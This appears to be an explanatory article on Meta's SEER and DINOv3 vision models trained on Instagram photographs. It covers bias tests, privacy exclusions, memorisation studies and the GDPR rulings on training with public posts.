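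### Tests that disagree

Meta's own results do not all favour Instagram data. In the indicators study, Goyal and colleagues repeated the harmful-label test on OpenImages MIAP, which shows people in everyday scenes instead of close-up faces. Models trained on Instagram were among those that gave harmful labels most often, whether or not they were trained with hashtags. The self-supervised model trained on ImageNet gave the fewest. The SEER team's harmful-label test used only close-up faces, so its good result may not hold for street-camera images.

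With a much smaller network, training on ImageNet's labels became competitive again on both sets of pictures. This matters for phones and cameras, which can run only small models.

Independent researchers had already raised concerns about bias in self-supervised vision models. Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, examined models from OpenAI and Google trained on ImageNet pictures. They measured how closely the models' embeddings associated groups of people with particular ideas, and reproduced eight biases that psychologists had found in humans, including some about race and gender. They attributed these biases to the stereotyped way people appear in pictures on the web.

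This is consistent with Meta's findings, because Meta's tests measure something else. A model can recognise men and women equally well and still place women closer to pictures of homes and men closer to pictures of offices. Those associations would affect a recruiter who used the model's embeddings to search for "people like our current managers". Steed and Caliskan did not test SEER or DINOv3, and pictures from Instagram could contain more or fewer stereotypes than ImageNet.

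Goyal and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as a full assessment, and the SEER team asks developers not to treat its scores as approval of any particular use. Both warnings are sensible. Meta designed the tests, collected the face pictures, trained most of the models and reported the results, so independent tests on new pictures would be more convincing.

### Who is missing because of privacy law

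SEER did best on Dollar Street's pictures from Europe, even though Meta had left EU pictures out of its Instagram training data. The European homes in Dollar Street all have medium or high incomes, and household objects such as kettles look much the same there as in prosperous American homes. The ImageNet pictures used in the last stage of training are also mostly Western.

The test would not detect every effect. Pictures of a Sámi festival in northern Sweden, or of the uniforms and road signs of a small EU country, may have no close equivalent elsewhere. Balanced sampling could not make up for their absence, because it can only keep more of the images already in the pool.

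The exclusion also protects Europeans only partially. If Meta went by the country of the account, a Parisian in a Brazilian tourist's photograph would still be in the data. DINOv3's age limit has a similar gap because it applies to the person who posts. It keeps out pictures that teenagers post themselves, but children in their parents' photographs can remain. Teenagers therefore appear in the dataset mainly in pictures that adults posted.

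A right to object changes the data less than excluding a country does, but its effect is harder to notice. Suppose a group posts 5% of the public photographs. If 20% of its members object and 2% of everybody else does, its share of the remaining photographs falls to 4.1%. People who have reason to fear surveillance may well object more often, and the model would then learn less about them.

### Whether the models remember photographs

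A self-supervised model may memorize details of some of its training pictures, even though it does not store the pictures themselves. Meehan and others (2023) tested this in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* by checking whether a model could be used to identify what was in a photograph from a piece of its background.

Researchers trained two models on different sets of ImageNet pictures. They then took a picture from the first model's set and cropped it to a corner that showed only background, such as water or grass. They used the first model's embeddings to find the most similar pictures in a separate public collection, and guessed that the missing object was the most common object in those pictures. They repeated this with the second model, which had not been trained on the original picture.

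The second model is the control, and it can often identify the object because some objects tend to appear with certain backgrounds, such as boats with water. If it identifies the object in 25 of 100 pictures and the first model does so in 40, the extra 15 are evidence of memorisation. Meehan and others found such memorisation in several self-supervised methods, and in some cases could reconstruct a picture of the missing object. The usual accuracy tests did not reveal the memorisation.

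In *Measuring Déjà Vu Memorization Efficiently* (2024), Kokhlikyan and others replaced the second model with a simpler estimate of what can be guessed from the background, so they could test large models that companies had already released. These models typically memorised less than similar ones the researchers had trained on smaller sets of pictures.

One likely reason is the number of times a network sees each picture. Meehan and others trained for many passes over the same pictures, and memorisation grew with longer training. SEER trained for 126,000 steps with 7,936 pictures each, one billion in total, so it saw each photograph about once. DINOv3's main training had a million steps of 4,096 pictures. A tenth of those steps used ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, so the network saw each of them about 320 times, compared with at most about twice for the average Instagram picture. By this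 measure, the ImageNet pictures are at greater risk. An Instagram picture that thousands of people reposted could be an exception, since each copy counts as another viewing unless the developer removes duplicates.

An attacker also needs a piece of the original photograph, and usually learns only what kind of thing was in the rest of it. That is a limited threat to most people, but it could matter to someone who published a picture after cropping it to hide who or what was beside them.

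The SEER team found that its model had learned to recognise where pictures were taken without being given locations. A person who removes the location data from a holiday picture before posting it may therefore still reveal the country, even if none of their photographs were in the training data.

### EU law on training with public posts

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to train on personal data, and a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data even if it is public. Meta relies on legitimate interests. This basis doesn't require the company to ask people for consent, but the company's interest must outweigh theirs, and they have a right to object.

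In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its AI on public posts by adults in the EU. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, had requested the pause. The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, for a common position.

The Board reached three main conclusions in Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant, and regulators must judge this case by case. Developers may rely on legitimate interests if the training is necessary for a lawful aim and people's rights do not outweigh that aim. This balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Finally, if a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model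 still contains personal data, later uses of it may be unlawful too.

Under the first answer, a company arguing that the GDPR no longer applies to its finished model has to show that memorisation tests like the one by Meehan and others recover practically nothing about individuals. Average results may not be enough, since memorising even one in a million of DINOv3's training photographs would mean memorising about 1,700 of them.

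Meta resumed its plan in 2025. That May the Irish regulator noted that the company had improved its notices, made the objection form easier to use and added safeguards. It required Meta to report on how well these measures worked. On 23 May the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a request by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW to stop the training. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not achieve it as effectively by milder means. They also gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. Meta began the training a few days later.

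The ruling came in urgent proceedings, where a court examines a case only briefly, so it settled less than a full trial would have. The case concerned Meta's plans for AI in general, especially generative AI, and not DINOv3. Vision models raise the same question about legitimate interests, but the objection that people did not choose to share their data may be stronger for photographs than for written posts, because a photograph can show bystanders who had no say in it and may not use Instagram.

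In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state explicitly that developers may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object. This proposal was separate from the AI Act changes that created Article 4a. The amendment would give developers more certainty and make the right to object the main protection for anyone who does not want their data included.

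The right to object works best for people with accounts. A user can fill in a form, and Meta can then leave that user's public posts out of future training, but models it has already trained do not change. Meta warned users that it might still use information about people who objected if they appeared in pictures others had shared. A non-user can write to the company, but the photographs are unlabelled, so Meta would have to search billions of pictures for that person's face. The GDPR does not require a company to identify people solely to comply with their requests, and such a search would be more intrusive than the training.
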